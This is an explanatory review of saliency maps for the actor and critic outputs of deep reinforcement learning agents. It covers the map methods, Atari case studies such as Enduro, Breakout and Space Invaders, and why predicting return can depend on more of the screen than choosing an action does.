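# Saliency maps of value estimates and action choices in reinforcement learning agents

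## Actors, critics and saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. The technique comes from image classification, where a map might show that the label "dog" depends mostly on the pixels of the dog's face. Researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many agents that play video games have an actor, which chooses an action, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Both use the same screen as input, but each has its own saliency map. The two maps often differ, and researchers disagree about what the difference means.

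Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether their methods are meant to explain an agent's overall behavior, a sequence of its actions, or a single action in one situation. A saliency map of the actor's output belongs in the last group, but a map of the critic's output fits none of them neatly, because it explains a value estimate that many agents use only during training and not to choose actions.

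### One frame of Breakout

In Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, the player scores points by sliding a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks and break them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play such games from the screen alone. They converted each frame of 210 by 160 pixels to grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84, and stacked the last four frames, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The resulting 28,224 numbers are the state, $s$.

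The action, $a$, is one of the four joystick inputs that Breakout accepts. The reward, $r$, is the change in score after the action. During training Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so their network learned to predict scoring events and not points. The agent's goal is a large return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

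$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for breaking a brick 50 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.61, and 100 steps from now by about 0.37. An accurate estimate of return therefore has to reflect events well beyond the next move.

A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the three quantities that build on it:

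$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi]$$
$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]$$
$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The Q-value $Q$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following the policy. The state value $V$ is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage $A$ is how much an action's Q-value exceeds that average, so $Q = V + A$.

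Suppose the ball is falling to the left of the paddle. In this invented example, $Q$ is 5.0 for "left" and 4.5 for each of the other three inputs, and the policy chooses "left" 80% of the time. Then $V$ is 4.9, the advantage of "left" is 0.1, and the advantage of each of the others is −0.4. The average advantage, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, is always zero.

In real agents, the advantages can be far smaller than this relative to the value. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values, in states whose average value was about 15. Nearly all of a Q-value there reflects how good the state is, and very little of it depends on the action.

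### Three kinds of agent

An actor learns by making actions more probable when they lead to high returns. Raw returns are noisy, because a good position yields a good return after almost any move. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) therefore subtract the critic's estimate $V(s)$ from the return $R$ and adjust the actor's weights in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,(R - V(s))$. The difference $R - V(s)$ estimates the advantage, and the critic's role in an actor-critic agent is to provide this baseline for judging each action.

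Their design uses one network for both the actor and the critic. The two share every layer except the last, which has a softmax output for the policy (softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one) and a single linear output for the value. The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) follow this design. Four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, feed a memory layer of 256 units, which feeds $n+1$ output units. The first $n$ outputs are the action logits, the raw scores of the $n$ actions, and the last is the value $V$.

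In this layout, each logit is a weighted sum of the 256 numbers in the memory layer, $h$, plus a constant, and so is $V$. A pixel can affect either output only through $h$, so the actor's and critic's gradients are different weightings of the same 256 patterns of sensitivity, one for each number in $h$. The actor's and critic's maps can still differ a great deal, but any difference comes from the final layer's weights.

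Other agents give the actor and the critic separate networks. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) describe a shared agent as having one function $\phi$ that turns the screen into features, and a separated agent as having two, $\phi_A$ and $\phi_C$, each with its own weights. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) called sharing the standard practice for agents that learn from pixels, but argued for separation because a critic may need image details that an actor does better without.

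Raileanu and Fergus point to earlier experiments in which completely separate actor and critic networks learned much worse than a shared network, apparently because the actor's training signal is sparse and noisy while the critic's is dense. They therefore gave the actor network an extra output that predicts advantages, using targets computed from the critic. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses the same arrangement. Even a separate actor may therefore have learned some of its features from information about return, so its saliency map may not be independent of the critic's.

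A Q-network has no actor. The 2013 Atari network estimates the Q-value of every action in a single run, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. Because every output is a value estimate, anyone who wants a map of the agent's choice has to construct it from Q-values. Wang and colleagues' dueling network is a variant that computes $V$ and the advantages in separate branches and then adds them.

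### Three ways to compute a map

Let $f(x)$ be the output of interest for an input $x$, with pixels $x_1, x_2$ and so on.

**Gradient saliency** is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient saliency maps for image classifiers. Its reasoning starts from a linear model, in which the weight on a pixel shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels. The method requires a differentiable network and access to its internals. It takes very little computation, because one backward pass, the operation that training already uses, gives the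 derivative for every pixel.

Gradient saliency can mislead because a derivative describes only tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency assigns no importance to $x$, even though it is the only input. Greydanus and colleagues object for a different reason, which is that the pixel changes that move an output fastest often produce an image unlike any real screen.

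**Perturbation saliency** replaces the tiny change with a visible one. The researcher alters one region of the image, runs the network again, and records how far the output moved:

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\rVert^2$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image with region $k$ altered. An early version, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of a photograph and tracked the classifier's output. The method requires running the network but not access to its internals, and it takes one extra run per region. Greydanus and colleagues blur regions of the screen and score every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, which takes 256 extra runs. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400. In a shared network, each run returns both the logits and the value, so the same runs supply both maps.

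Choosing the alteration is difficult. It should remove information without adding any, but a grey square adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. The size of the altered region also limits how fine the map can be, regardless of the network.

**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up derivatives along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

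$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. Like gradient saliency, the method requires a differentiable network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$.

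How useful completeness is depends on the baseline. For an image classifier, a black image is a sensible stand-in for "nothing there", and its scores are close to zero. For a game-playing critic, a black screen may never occur in the game, and $V$ of that screen is whatever the network outputs, so the attributions explain a difference from an arbitrary number. The straight path is also a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the proofs that single out integrated gradients all fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

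### The choice of output is the choice of question

All three formulas require a choice of $f$. A saliency map describes one of an agent's outputs, which can be a single number or a list of numbers, rather than the agent as a whole.

Even "the actor's output" is ambiguous. Simonyan and colleagues worked with a classifier's raw score for a class and not its probability, because the probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall. Greydanus and colleagues likewise use the logits, which gave them sharper maps, and measure the change in the whole list at once. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, instead take the gradient of $\log \pi(a|s)$, the log-probability of one action. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, that gradient works out to

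$$\nabla_x \log \pi(a|s) = \nabla_x z_a - \sum_b \pi(b|s)\,\nabla_x z_b$$

The gradient of an action's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. A pixel that raises every logit equally changes no action probability, so its log-probability gradient is zero. Its gradient in a map of the single logit is not zero, and a perturbation score computed on the list of logits would also count such a change. Two papers can therefore contain different "actor maps" of the same agent on the same frame and both be correct.

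Because $Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$, the gradient of $Q(s,\text{left})$ is the gradient of $V(s)$ plus the gradient of $A(s,\text{left})$. A saliency map of that Q-value therefore mixes what makes the state good with what makes "left" better than the alternatives. Subtracting another action's Q-value cancels $V(s)$, which is the idea behind contrastive attribution.

### Two impressions, three views

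People who compare the two maps often form two impressions of the critic's map. One is that it is more diffuse, meaning that its total saliency is spread over many locations. Trumpp and colleagues report this for the space shooter Starpilot, where their critic maps cover large parts of the scene, while the actor maps of one of their two architectures concentrate on the ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. They regard the spread as natural, since $V$ assesses the whole state. Diffuseness can be measured by dividing a map by its sum, so that the entries $p_i$ add to one, and computing either the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ or the share of saliency in the top few locations.

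The other impression is that the critic's map highlights things that matter for later reward rather than for the immediate action. The best-known example is from the racing game Enduro, where Wang and colleagues found that $V$ was sensitive to the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage was sensitive to cars directly ahead. (Their dueling network has no actor, so the advantage branch stands in for one.) Neither impression implies the other, because a map could highlight only a single distant object, or be spread over clutter that doesn't affect later reward.

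There are three views of what such differences mean. Greydanus and colleagues read the maps fairly directly, taking the actor's map to show what the current choice depends on and the critic's to show where reward is likely to come from. A rival view is that neither $V$ nor a single Q-value can explain an action, because an action is a choice among alternatives, so saliency maps should show the difference between the Q-values of two actions. The most sceptical view treats every saliency map as a source of hypotheses, which become explanations only after they are confirmed by an intervention (a controlled change to the game or the network). That standard would be demanding for much of the existing work, since *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps of such agents as having served mainly as an exploratory tool.

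## The case that critic maps show where reward is expected

Training pushes a critic's output, V, towards the discounted reward that the agent goes on to collect. By definition, then, if altering a patch of the screen changes V, the network's forecast of later reward depends on that patch. Greydanus and colleagues go further and treat the critic's map as a picture of where an agent's points will come from, such as a gap in a wall or an alien in the line of fire, and the actor's map as a picture of what the next move depends on. On this reading, someone with both maps could see what an agent is doing and what it stands to gain.

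The view grew out of two papers, by Wang and colleagues (2015) and Greydanus and colleagues (2018). Both describe small networks that play Atari games and were trained with methods now about a decade old. Their maps still became the standard examples. Two of the three kinds of saliency map that *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) evaluated came from these papers.

### Two frames of Enduro

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to show that a Q-network learns better with a separate branch for the state value, and they used saliency maps to illustrate why. They argued that in many states the choice of action hardly matters. In Enduro, for example, steering left or right makes a difference only when a collision is near. But the value of the state matters at every step, because training uses the estimate for each state to correct the estimate for the state before it.

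Their network therefore has three shared convolutional layers and then splits. One branch has a layer of 512 units and a single output for V. The other has its own 512 units and one output per action, for the advantages. After training, Wang and colleagues computed a gradient map for each branch:

$$M^V = \big|\nabla_s \hat V(s)\big| \qquad M^A = \big|\nabla_s \hat A(s, a^*)\big|, \quad a^* = \arg\max_a \hat A(s,a)$$

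The hats mark the network's estimates. $M^A$ covers only $a^*$, the action with the highest estimated advantage. Both maps have the same dimensions as the input, so Wang and colleagues could overlay them in red on the game frame.

The saliency maps cover two moments of play. In the first, there are no cars in front of the agent. The value map highlights the road, especially the horizon, and the score, while the advantage map is nearly blank. In the second, a car is immediately ahead, and the advantage map highlights it. The natural interpretation is that a car on the horizon will affect the agent's score later, whichever way it steers now, whereas a car just in front makes the current choice of action important.

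The agent played the game well, which helps because an incompetent agent's map could show almost anything. It averaged 2,258 points, compared with 1,212 for an earlier network without the two branches and 861 for a human player.

Still, this evidence comes from two frames of one game, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often the pattern holds. The advantage map looks blank beside the bright value map partly because advantages are usually much smaller than values. The value branch also only approximates V, because the way the network combines its branches leaves V off by a constant. The bright score display fits poorly with the view that critic maps show where reward is expected, because it records points the agent already has.

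Another problem with calling the marked regions places where reward is expected is that the formulas take absolute values, which discards the sign. In Enduro, a distant car is both a chance to earn points by overtaking and something to crash into. The map would look the same whether the network treated the car as good or bad.

### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues developed their method because they found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret. Their gradient maps differed slightly from those of Wang and colleagues, because the notebook accompanying their paper weights the gradient of each action's logit by the logit itself. They trained their agents for 40 million frames per game with a discount factor of 0.99, using A3C, the asynchronous actor-critic method of Mnih, Badia and colleagues. Each agent receives one greyscale frame at a time, so its memory layer,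 an LSTM, has to carry forward any information it needs from earlier frames, such as the direction of a ball.

To score a location $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$, they first make a blurred copy of the whole frame, $B_t$, using a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 3$. They then build a mask $M(i,j)$, a bell-shaped bump centred on the location with a variance of $\sigma^2 = 25$, or a standard deviation of five pixels. The mask determines how much of the blurred copy to mix in at each pixel:

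$$I'_t = I_t + M(i,j) \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

Here $I'_t$ is the altered frame, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a mask that peaks at 1, the blurred copy makes up all of the centre pixel, 61% of a pixel five steps away and 14% of a pixel ten steps away. The altered patch therefore has no hard edge, unlike the grey squares of earlier perturbation methods. If the patch lies over the ball in Pong, the ball becomes a smear and the network has less information about its exact position.

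Next they run the network on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames unchanged, and compute the perturbation score. This score is half the squared change in the list of logits for the actor's map, and half the squared change in V for the critic's. They repeat the process at every fifth pixel in each direction, stretch the grid of scores to the size of the screen, and colour the actor's map blue and the critic's red.

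They say this works better than a gradient map because the change in output approximates a derivative in one chosen direction, from the frame towards its blurred version, so the frame changes only in ways a viewer can recognise.

The method is well suited to comparing actor and critic because both maps come from the same altered frames and the same shared network. Differences between the red and blue regions therefore cannot come from the choice of blur or from separate training, and show that V and the logits respond to different parts of the screen.

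Unlike gradient maps, the blur method also can't detect sensitivity in areas of plain colour, because blurring leaves them unchanged. An empty stretch of road scores zero, even if V would change sharply when a car appeared there. The sign is missing here too, because the score squares the change in V. This would be easy to fix by subtracting the V of the blurred frame from the V of the original, which would show whether the object in the patch raises or lowers the forecast.

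### The tunnel and the alien

Greydanus and colleagues first studied agents that exceeded human baselines at Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each and looked in them for the agents' strategies.

Breakout provides the best evidence for this view. Strong players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces between the ceiling and the top row of bricks, scoring repeatedly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's map was fairly inactive before the agent started on a tunnel, although they had expected good tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Twenty frames later, the map marked the far left of the wall, and it kept marking that region for the next 70 frames. They describe the agent as switching into and out of a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, and say that once a site is salient,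 it stays salient until the tunnel is finished.

The late start can still fit the view that critic maps show where reward is expected, because distant rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 70 steps away counts for about half its size, and one 300 steps away for only about 5%. A critic trained on such returns would probably respond little to a tunnel that the agent may dig much later. Its map can show only reward expected within roughly the next one or two hundred steps.

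In this example the critic's map is also concentrated on one corner of one wall. Greydanus and colleagues write that the regions most salient to the actor are generally very different from those most salient to the critic, but they don't measure how much the maps overlap or how spread out either one is. Their paper supports the idea that critic maps show where reward is expected much better than the idea that critic maps are spread out.

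Space Invaders is harder to reconcile with the idea that critic maps show where reward is expected. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from watching the agent play whether it sprayed shots at clusters of aliens or aimed at particular ones. The maps suggested that it aimed. The actor's map marked a new target while the critic's map still marked an alien the agent had recently destroyed. The agent then fired at the new target, and the critic's map marked that target before the reward came in.

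So the critic's map did highlight a source of points before the points arrived, but the actor's map highlighted it earlier. If the critic's map is the one that shows expected reward, it should have highlighted the alien first, since the reward for hitting it was already upcoming when the agent began to line up its shot.

A possible explanation is that some alien will soon yield points, and V depends little on which one until a shot is on its way to a particular target. Steering, however, depends on the choice of target right away. If this is correct, the critic's map marks reward that is close to certain, and the actor's map gives an earlier sign of what the agent is going to do. The alien that the agent had already destroyed is harder to explain, because it could yield no more points.

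Maps from different stages of training show a pattern similar to the one in the Breakout video. Greydanus and colleagues took frames from games played by the fully trained agents and made saliency maps of them using copies of the networks saved every ten million training frames. The early Breakout maps have no clear focus. Later, the critic's map focuses on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes, and the actor's map focuses on the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents seem to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps centre on the shield in front of the ship. The fully trained agent aims at its targets, including the high-value ship that crosses the top of the screen.

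Because the maps for every stage use the same frames from expert play, differences between them can't come from different screens. But a half-trained agent would seldom have reached a wall with a tunnel in it, so some of the blur in the early maps may be the network's response to input it has rarely received.

### Objects that the memory can predict

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached and the agent moved its paddle into place, the saliency map marked the paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the shot, the map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent exploits the game's determinism and needs little information about the ball and the opponent from any one frame because both move predictably.

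That may be true, but the method would produce a similar map for an agent that follows the ball closely, because it blurs only the current frame. The LSTM has already received the ball's earlier positions, and if those are enough to work out where the ball is now, blurring it in one frame has almost no effect. A dark region may mean that the object doesn't matter to the agent, or only that the current frame adds no new information about it.

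The critic's maps have the same weakness. Aliens in Space Invaders move in formation, and after several seconds of play, a network's estimate of how many are left may not depend on the latest frame. Blurring the same region in several successive frames would be a fairer test, although it would also take the agent further from normal play.

Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory directly by shrinking the LSTM's stored state by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they found no clear pattern in Space Invaders. They call the result preliminary and point out that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at such a moment. They measured only the effect on the policy, so the experiment does not show how much V depends on memory.

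Actor maps can also highlight things far from the player, so a bright distant region does not by itself identify a map as the critic's. Greydanus and colleagues used the actor's maps, but not the critic's, to find out why A3C did not reach human level in Enduro, Frostbite or Ms Pacman. In Enduro, the actor's map highlighted the distant mountains and missed a rival car that the agent should have been tracking, which is nearly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found in that game. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating platforms, it highlighted the goal at the top of the screen and not the platform the agent was jumping to. This focus on faraway things that matter later, if at all, may be exactly what is wrong with these agents.

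### Hint pixels and a survey of 31 students

In the paper's most careful validation, Greydanus and colleagues deliberately gave agents a weakness. They took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most probable action in a row of pixels at the top of each frame, with one pixel per action. They then trained new agents by supervised learning to predict the expert's policy. These agents could succeed by reading the hint pixels and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way, but their hint pixels held random values.

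Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the overfit agents from the controls by watching them play. In all three games, however, the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels for the overfit agents and the game itself for the controls.

This is good evidence that the blur method can find a region that an agent's choices depend on, but much weaker evidence about critics. The planted pixels encode an action, not how much reward lies ahead. The new agents learned to copy a policy, and the paper describes no training of V in this experiment. A matching test for the critic would plant pixels that encode the expert's expected return, train a critic that could predict the return from them alone, and check whether the red map highlights them. Greydanus and colleagues did not run such a test, so their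 validation covers the blue maps and leaves readers to judge the red ones by eye.

A survey of 31 students at Oregon State University used the same agents. The students watched an overfit agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After the videos without maps, 11 students said the control agent had the more robust strategy and 15 said the overfit agent did. After the videos with maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the overfit agent. The other 5 could not tell either time.

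Students were also asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 21 named the ball before seeing the maps, and 21 named the hint pixels after seeing them. The maps clearly helped, though some of the improvement could come from a second look, since every student saw the plain videos first. Both questions are about how the agents choose, and no result in the survey shows that people can learn anything about expected reward from a critic's map.

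### Later pairs of maps

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained dueling networks on Breakout and Seaquest to check whether the Enduro finding held in other games. Their clearest maps came from guided backpropagation, a version of gradient saliency that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. In Breakout, the value branch responded more strongly to the place where the ball would break through the wall, while the advantage branch responded slightly more to the agent's position.

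In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air and earns extra reward for surfacing with six rescued divers. With six on board, the best agent's value map gave more weight to the display of collected divers than its advantage map did. A weaker agent never learned to surface, but its value map marked the oxygen bar when the air had run out. This is a strong reason to map the critic separately, because the agent's behaviour would never show that its value estimate depended on the oxygen bar. However, the map doesn't show whether the bar raised or lowered that estimate. An empty bar means that the episode is about to end, so the map was marking the end of reward.

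All these comparisons use selected frames, and Rosynski and colleagues judged the differences by eye. When they examined A3C agents, which have a true actor and critic, the results depended on the saliency method. They had to multiply the actor's gradients by 250 to make them visible. With Grad-CAM, which combines a convolutional layer's feature maps into a coarse heat map, the actor and critic maps for Seaquest both highlighted the fish and the submarine.

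Later work gives the original Enduro finding mixed support. George (2021), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, applied the blur method to an Enduro agent with an attention mechanism. The actor's map marked oncoming cars and the curve of the road, much as the view predicts. The critic's map mostly marked the score, whereas Wang and colleagues saw both the score and the horizon marked. This difference may be partly because the blur method is insensitive to empty road. In Ms Pacman, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) also reports that one agent's critic map marked the score, while another's marked paths that the player might take later.

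This objection does not apply to the Breakout tunnel. XAITK-Saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a software tutorial that follows the preprocessing of Greydanus and colleagues, keeps only rows 35 to 195 of each Breakout frame. The score is above row 35, so a critic given the cropped frame does not receive the score.

Policy and value maps sometimes show no meaningful difference. Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, computed gradient maps of the policy and the value for agents that play scenes from the shooting game Doom. In one scene the agent faces a single monster, and both maps highlight the area around it. The maps should coincide here if the value map shows where reward is expected, because the monster is both the agent's target and the only source of positive reward, and killing it ends the episode. Comparing the two maps is informative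 only in games where the agent's target and the source of reward are in different places.

Garcin and colleagues found that when the actor and critic have separate networks, the actor's features tend to hold information relevant to choosing an action, while the critic's specialise in value and in how the environment changes. This makes it likely that their saliency maps differ, although the finding concerns what the features encode and not which parts of the screen they come from. It also doesn't directly apply to the agents of Greydanus and colleagues, whose actor and critic share features.

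Other researchers have built the two maps into the agent. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) describes an agent with one attention map that feeds the state value and another for each action's advantage, and it interprets the first as marking whatever is important for scoring throughout the game. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) gives the actor and critic branches of an A3C agent a learned mask each, a grid of weights between 0 and 1 that multiplies the branch's features at every location. Such masks are part of the agent's computation, not saliency maps, but they are easily interpreted the same way.

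The critic's masks fit well with the idea that critic maps show where reward is expected. At the start of Ms Pacman, the mask covers the entire screen, and it shrinks as the player eats the cookies and the value estimate V falls. In Space Invaders, it covers all the invaders and shrinks as they disappear. The actor's masks centre more on the player's surroundings and the next target.

Itaya and colleagues then tested the actor's mask by inverting it, so that the agent used the regions the mask had previously suppressed. Average scores fell by more than 90% in all six games, including a drop from 640 to 1.8 in Breakout. They did not invert the critic's mask. Game scores could not have tested it, because the critic's branch does not affect a trained agent's actions. Checking the critic's mask would require comparing V with the rewards the agent goes on to collect.

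## Why predicting return can need more of the image than choosing an action

To choose an action, an agent only has to rank its options. If something on the screen raises the Q-value of every action by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the actor can ignore it. But V rises too, and the critic's estimate is accurate only if it reflects everything that affects later reward, including things that no available action can change. This is a reason to expect the actor's and critic's saliency maps to differ, regardless of how anyone interprets a frame from Enduro or Breakout.

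### Two levels that call for the same move

Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry. Their example comes from Ninja, one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates each level's layout and colours from a random seed. The player must reach a goal that is always somewhere to the right, beyond the edge of the opening screen. Two of the levels open with the agent, the bombs and the platform in equivalent positions, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. In both, the best move is to go right. An agent trained with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, finished the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50.

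Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1 and that the discount factor is 0.99. The values of the two opening screens are then

$$V_{\text{black}} = 0.99^{24} \approx 0.79 \qquad V_{\text{blue}} = 0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

An actor can treat the two screens as identical. A critic that did so would have to give both the same value, at best about 0.70, which is off by 0.09 each time. To be more accurate, it has to distinguish the levels, and only the background lets it do that on the opening screen. The background has no effect on the return, and predicts it only because the agent trains on a small, fixed set of levels and can memorise how long each one is.

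The advantage hardly differs between the two levels. If the agent waits for one step, it reaches the goal one step later, which multiplies its return by $\gamma$. The advantage of waiting is therefore about $-(1-\gamma)V$, or −0.008 in the black level and −0.006 in the blue one. These advantages differ by only 0.002, compared with 0.18 for the values. Raileanu and Fergus likewise found that doing nothing had nearly equal advantages in the two levels, in both the true advantages and the agent's predictions.

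In the real game, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.999, so the true values are about 9.76 and 9.51. The gap is much narrower than in the example with 0.99, but the PPO agent still predicted a higher value for the shorter level.

Other results also suggest that the critic had memorised its levels. The value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line during a Ninja level, as the true value does, although single screens do not show how many steps remain. An agent trained on 10,000 levels played unseen levels better, but its predictions did not follow that line. In Ninja, Climber and Jumper, the predicted values of different opening screens also became more alike as the number of training levels grew. A critic's use of scenery therefore depends on how it was trained. With enough levels, memorising becomes impractical and the critic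 predicts something closer to an average value.

Raileanu and Fergus also changed the pixels directly. They took 1,000 screens from 20 training levels and redrew each one with ten other backgrounds, without changing the state of the game. The value predictions of ordinary agents changed more than the advantage predictions of their own separated agents. This is their most relevant result for saliency, because it shows outputs responding to a known part of the image. But they compared raw differences, and advantages are usually much smaller than values, so scale may explain some of the contrast. They found no significant difference in how much the policies changed, and they warn that their measure of policy change is unreliable because several Procgen actions do the same thing.

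Their agent with separate networks scored 162% of PPO's score on unseen levels. When they trained its actor network to predict the value instead of the advantage, the agent did worse on unseen levels, which suggests that the value target itself is partly responsible for poor generalization. In September 2026, *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* still cites this asymmetry as its reason for separating the networks.

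### Telling only the critic which level it is

If the critic needs the level's identity and the actor doesn't, an agent should learn better when only its critic receives it. Liu, Meng and colleagues tested this in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) by giving the critic an arbitrary index number for each training level.

They show the problem with leaving out the index using two environments, one easy and one hard, that share a state. The same two actions earn rewards of 1 and 0.9 in the easy environment and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the first action is always better. A critic that cannot distinguish the environments settles on an average of about 0.6. Measured against that average, the worse action in the easy environment appears to have an advantage of +0.3, so training reinforces it. The better action in the hard environment appears to have an advantage of −0.4, so training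 discourages it. This slows learning, although in their simplified model the agent still reaches the best policy eventually.

Across Procgen, a critic with a separate output for each training level raised the average return on unseen levels by 40.8%, with each game's returns scaled by the ordinary agent's score. In BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot walks over generated terrain, the better of two designs raised the return on unseen terrain from 90.7 to 190.4. When the actor as well as the critic received the level's index, returns collapsed on both training and unseen terrain.

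The index is a single label, so very little information can separate one level's values from another's. But when Liu and colleagues added one learned constant per level to an ordinary critic's estimate in a pole-balancing task with two strengths of gravity, this recovered only part of the improvement. The size of the correction depended on the state, so the critic had to combine the label with the rest of its input.

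### A problem with an easy policy and a hard value

The asymmetry can also arise without memorising levels. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) constructed a family of problems and proved that the best policy is simple but has a complex value function. The state is a diagram of a logic circuit with $n$ gates, along with the outputs computed so far. Each action computes the output of one gate, and the agent earns a reward if the final gate's output is 1.

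A good policy is to pick any gate in the circuit whose inputs are already known. The value depends on whether the final output will be 1, and predicting that requires evaluating the whole circuit. Feng and Zhong prove that a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the policy but, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, not the value. The policy and the value also depend on different parts of the input. Changing an AND gate to an OR gate doesn't affect which gates have known inputs, but it can change the final output and therefore the value.

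They also fitted networks of various sizes to the policies and Q-values of agents trained on four simulated robot tasks, and the relative error was larger for the Q-values in every case. The policy isn't always simpler than the value, though. In another family of problems in the same paper, the best policy and its value are both NP-complete, so neither is easy. And when the best move depends on something far away, such as which branch of a maze leads to the exit, an actor needs the distant parts of the image too.

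### What separate networks learn

Garcin and colleagues measured the asymmetry inside trained networks. They compared shared and separated agents, and asked how much each set of features reveals about the level, the return and the way the game moves from one step to the next. Their unit is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. Garcin and colleagues estimated it at the end of training from 4,096 sampled time steps per agent.

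Garcin and colleagues motivate their measures with an invented assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each one. It gets a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The levels differ in their part specifications and in the number and order of the parts. They then look for the best features for each network, defined as those that distinguish as few situations as possible without losing performance.

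The best actor features distinguish only two situations, "accept this part" and "reject this part". They determine the agent's action but contain no information about the next part and little about the level. The best critic features distinguish a situation for each possible value, which in this example depends only on how many parts are left. Critic features at consecutive steps are strongly linked, because twelve parts left becomes eleven. They also contain more information about the level, since only long levels ever have many parts left.

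The critic's features would be a poor basis for choosing actions. An agent that knew only how many parts were left could not tell whether the current part was defective, so its best policy would be to reject every part to keep the episode from ending early. Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared network generally can't have the best features for both predicting return and choosing actions.

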